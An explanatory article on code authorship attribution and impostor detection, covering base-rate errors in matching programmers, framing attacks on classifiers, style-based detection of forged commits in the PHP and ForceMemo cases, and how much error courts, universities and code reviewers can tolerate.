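Letting a classifier decline to answer helps only if its confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. In tests that Yemets and Horváth describe, classifiers that answered only when most confident were almost always right about contest code. On coursework with one expected solution, confidence did not indicate accuracy, and even the most confident answers were unreliable. Every program in these tests was written by one of the candidate authors, so the tests don't show whether low confidence would reveal that a program was written by someone else.

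### How an accurate test can accuse mostly innocent people

Suppose investigators compare a piece of malware with code by 1,000 programmers, exactly one of whom wrote the malware. Their verification tool is 95% accurate, meaning it reports a match for 95% of true authors and wrongly reports one for 5% of everyone else.

| | Number | Expected matches |
|---|---|---|
| True author | 1 | 0.95 |
| Other programmers | 999 | 49.95 |

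The tool is expected to match about 50 innocent people, so the chance that a matched programmer wrote the malware is 0.95/50.9, or about 2%. In general, if *p* is the chance of guilt before the test, *s* the share of true authors the tool matches and *f* the share of other people it matches, the chance of guilt after a match is

*p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Raising the tool's accuracy to 99% would increase the chance that a matched person wrote the code to only about 9%. Other evidence can raise it much more. If investigators had already narrowed the case to two equally likely suspects, a match from the original tool would mean a 95% chance that the matched suspect was the author. If the true author was not among the 1,000, all 50 or so matches would be false.

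*Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education* (Horváth, 2026) measured a similar effect with 500 contest programmers. Its verification model usually scored a program higher when it was paired with its true author than with someone else. The ROC AUC, which is the chance of ranking a randomly chosen true pair above a randomly chosen false one, was 0.959. But there were 499 false pairs for every true one, so about 20 false pairs would outrank a typical true pair. Average precision, which reflects how many of the highest-ranked pairs are true, was only 0.067.

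These calculations assume that innocent people match by accident. But an attacker can also frame someone, and the tree search made classifiers attribute contest code to a chosen victim in up to about 80% of attempts. In the case with two suspects, suppose the second would, if guilty, have imitated the first and had an 80% chance of fooling the tool. If the tool then matches the malware to the first suspect, the chance that he wrote it is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or 54%, instead of 95%. Investigators cannot tell from the classifier's output alone which calculation applies.

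### Finding impostors in software repositories

Verification may be more useful when a person will check the results anyway. An attacker who steals a developer's account can submit malicious code under that developer's name, and the usual security checks confirm only that the account had permission. In August 2026, Ravich and Fire tested whether coding style could help reveal such impostors.

They used their UniXcoder verification model, which they had trained and tested on 398,505 Linux kernel patches by 4,474 developers. A patch is a set of changes that a developer submits with a short message describing them. The table compares versions of the model that received different parts of each patch.

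| Input | ROC AUC |
|---|---|
| Code only | 0.907 |
| Message only | 0.931 |
| Code and message | 0.932 |

Adding the code to the message therefore improved the result by only 0.001. That comparison slightly understates the value of code, because the combined model received only the first 200 characters of each message. When both models could use up to 3,000 characters, adding code raised the score from 0.913 to 0.920.

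Ravich and Fire then built a detector that compares each new patch with the same account's recent ones and ranks the most unusual first. It uses the message for small patches, the code for large ones and both for those in between. They ran it on two real attacks without retraining the model.

#### The PHP and ForceMemo attacks

In March 2021, someone submitted two patches to the programming language PHP under the names of two well-known maintainers, Rasmus Lerdorf and Nikita Popov. The patches were labeled as typo fixes but would have let attackers run their own code on servers. Other maintainers caught them before any release. The detector ranked both forgeries in the top 1.03% among 26,680 patches by project members.

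In 2026, the ForceMemo attackers used stolen accounts to rewrite existing patches in hundreds of Python projects. They kept the victim's name and the original date but replaced the code with malware, often with a bland message such as "Update README.md". Ravich and Fire examined 40 of the projects and could score 28 forged patches. A reviewer would have had to read one genuine patch before reaching the typical forgery, and the median review burden was 0.8% of a project's queue.

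| Basis for ranking | PHP: genuine patches above the lower-ranked forgery | ForceMemo: median share of the queue to review |
|---|---|---|
| Message only | 605 | 21.4% |
| Code only | 13,622 | 6.1% |
| Chosen by patch size | 274 | 0.8% |

The PHP result came from the commit messages. If the detector had used only the code, a reviewer would have had to read about half the queue to find both forgeries. The forged ForceMemo patches were all large, so the detector scored them on their code.

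The PHP case includes only two forgeries, too few to estimate a detection rate for similar cases. In the ForceMemo data, another 34 forgeries could not be scored, mainly because the victims had too few earlier patches available. Four of the 28 projects also required reviewing 31% to 42% of the queue, because the victims' own patches were so varied or so large that the malware did not stand out.

Ravich and Fire did not test an impostor who deliberately copied the victim's messages or code. The attackers in both cases borrowed names and, in the ForceMemo case, dates. Ravich and Fire point out that messages are easier to imitate than code, since anyone can read a maintainer's old ones. Forged code also has to work and fit the project, which may make imitation harder, but the attacks on contest code show that software can automate much of this. An attacker who knew about the detector could also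 change the size of a patch to choose which kind of evidence the detector used.

### How much error each use can tolerate

A ranking of patches for review can be useful despite many false alarms. A PHP reviewer working down the list would have found the two forgeries among the first 276 patches, so more than 99% of the patches reviewed would have been genuine. That is acceptable if each false alarm takes a few minutes to read. The ranking would be a poor basis for blocking patches automatically, and Ravich and Fire recommend using it alongside ordinary code review and access controls.

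Attribution can suggest where investigators might look first. Yemets and Horváth's classifier put the true author among its top ten names 88.2% of the time for the 1,000 most active contestants in their data. The figure was 36.5% for 1,000 contestants with only about ten solutions each, and 1.6% for coursework by 690 students, about the same as picking ten names at random. Investigators would therefore need to test the classifier on the same kind of code, with a similar amount per suspect, before relying on a shortlist.

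A classifier that would be worthless in a fair trial can still put a pseudonymous programmer in danger if it produces a shortlist. A repressive government that doesn't mind accusing innocent people may be willing to question ten developers to find one.

Proof of authorship in court or at a university hearing requires much more. Yemets and Horváth conclude that attribution should never be the only evidence in a misconduct case, and Horváth also rejects it as independent proof. A student's style can change for innocent reasons, such as learning a better method, receiving permitted help or switching editors. Drafts and a record of how the work developed may be more informative. When Horváth added features such as the timing and size of students' changes, the average share of programs attributed correctly rose from 9.4% to 23.3%, but more than three quarters of attributions were still wrong.

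To quantify the strength of a match in court, an expert would need to know how often the method wrongly matches code like the code in dispute, including code by people who aren't on the list of suspects and by people imitating the accused. A classifier's accuracy on contest programs doesn't measure this error rate.
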